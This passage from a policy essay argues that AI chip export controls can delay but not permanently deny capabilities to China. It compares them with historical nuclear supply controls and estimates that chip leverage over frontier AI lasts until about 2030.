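| 3 | 46 | 3,700 | 1,560,000 |

Chip controls can keep a country behind the frontier for as long as the leader has many more chips, since the leader benefits from better methods too, but they can't keep a particular capability out of reach for long, because better methods reduce the number of chips it requires. A government with a twentieth of the chips needed today would have enough after about 14 months at the faster rate, or about two years and nine months at the slower one. In practice, Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only about seven months, according to an Epoch AI comparison cited in the Bank of Finland's BOFIT *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

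If the worst risk comes from the most powerful system in existence, a regime must mainly restrain the few developers at the frontier, and chokepoints help. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, the number of governments whose cooperation matters grows every year. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That number is trivial at today's frontier, but by the third year of the faster scenario it would be enough to reach such a fixed ability.

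### What nuclear suppliers achieved

Governments have overestimated a chokepoint before. At the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the known supplies of good uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union built one in four years, using ore from Central Asia and from Soviet-occupied Germany and its neighbours.

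Later controls did better. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978 under American pressure, which closed Pakistan's easiest route to plutonium. Pakistan enriched uranium instead, using parts from European companies and centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s, about 15 years after it began. India lost most foreign help after its 1974 test but learned to make its own reactors and heavy water, and tested again in 1998. North Korea mined its own uranium, built a reactor based on a published British design and tested a bomb in 2006.

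Supply controls delayed these three governments and probably discouraged others that wanted a bomb less, but they did not stop a government that was willing to spend decades and accept isolation. This suggests chip controls could buy time too, though the two technologies differ in ways that make the comparison uncertain. The most advanced lithography machines are far harder to copy than a centrifuge. Chips also become obsolete, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep getting new ones, whereas a few bombs may satisfy a government for decades. But chip controls may be harder to sustain because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability may fall threefold or even 13-fold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall nearly as fast.

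### How long the advantage might last

The best argument for lasting leverage is that China is behind at several stages of chip production. Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent of ASML's best lithography machines until after 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling on that scale is implausible and would cost over $40 billion. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason for the United States to keep its controls.

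The opposing case is that China needs large numbers of good enough chips and is getting closer to making them. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, raised its share of the world market for ordinary memory from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* calls China's gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "one cycle, not one decade", though Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a claim by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that he leads more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, though he has an interest in sounding confident. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, and export controls give Chinese developers a reason to improve Huawei's software.

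The two sides are partly answering different questions. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for China, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, so China would still be far behind. It is also between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will produce in 2026, which would be more than enough to train models like today's.

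Control of the chip supply will therefore probably give leverage over frontier AI until about 2030, and over today's capabilities for perhaps one to three years. Negotiators would have to work quickly to use either. The Additional Protocol took six years to agree after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. If new inspection rules took as long after an AI accident in 2027, they would be ready in 2033.
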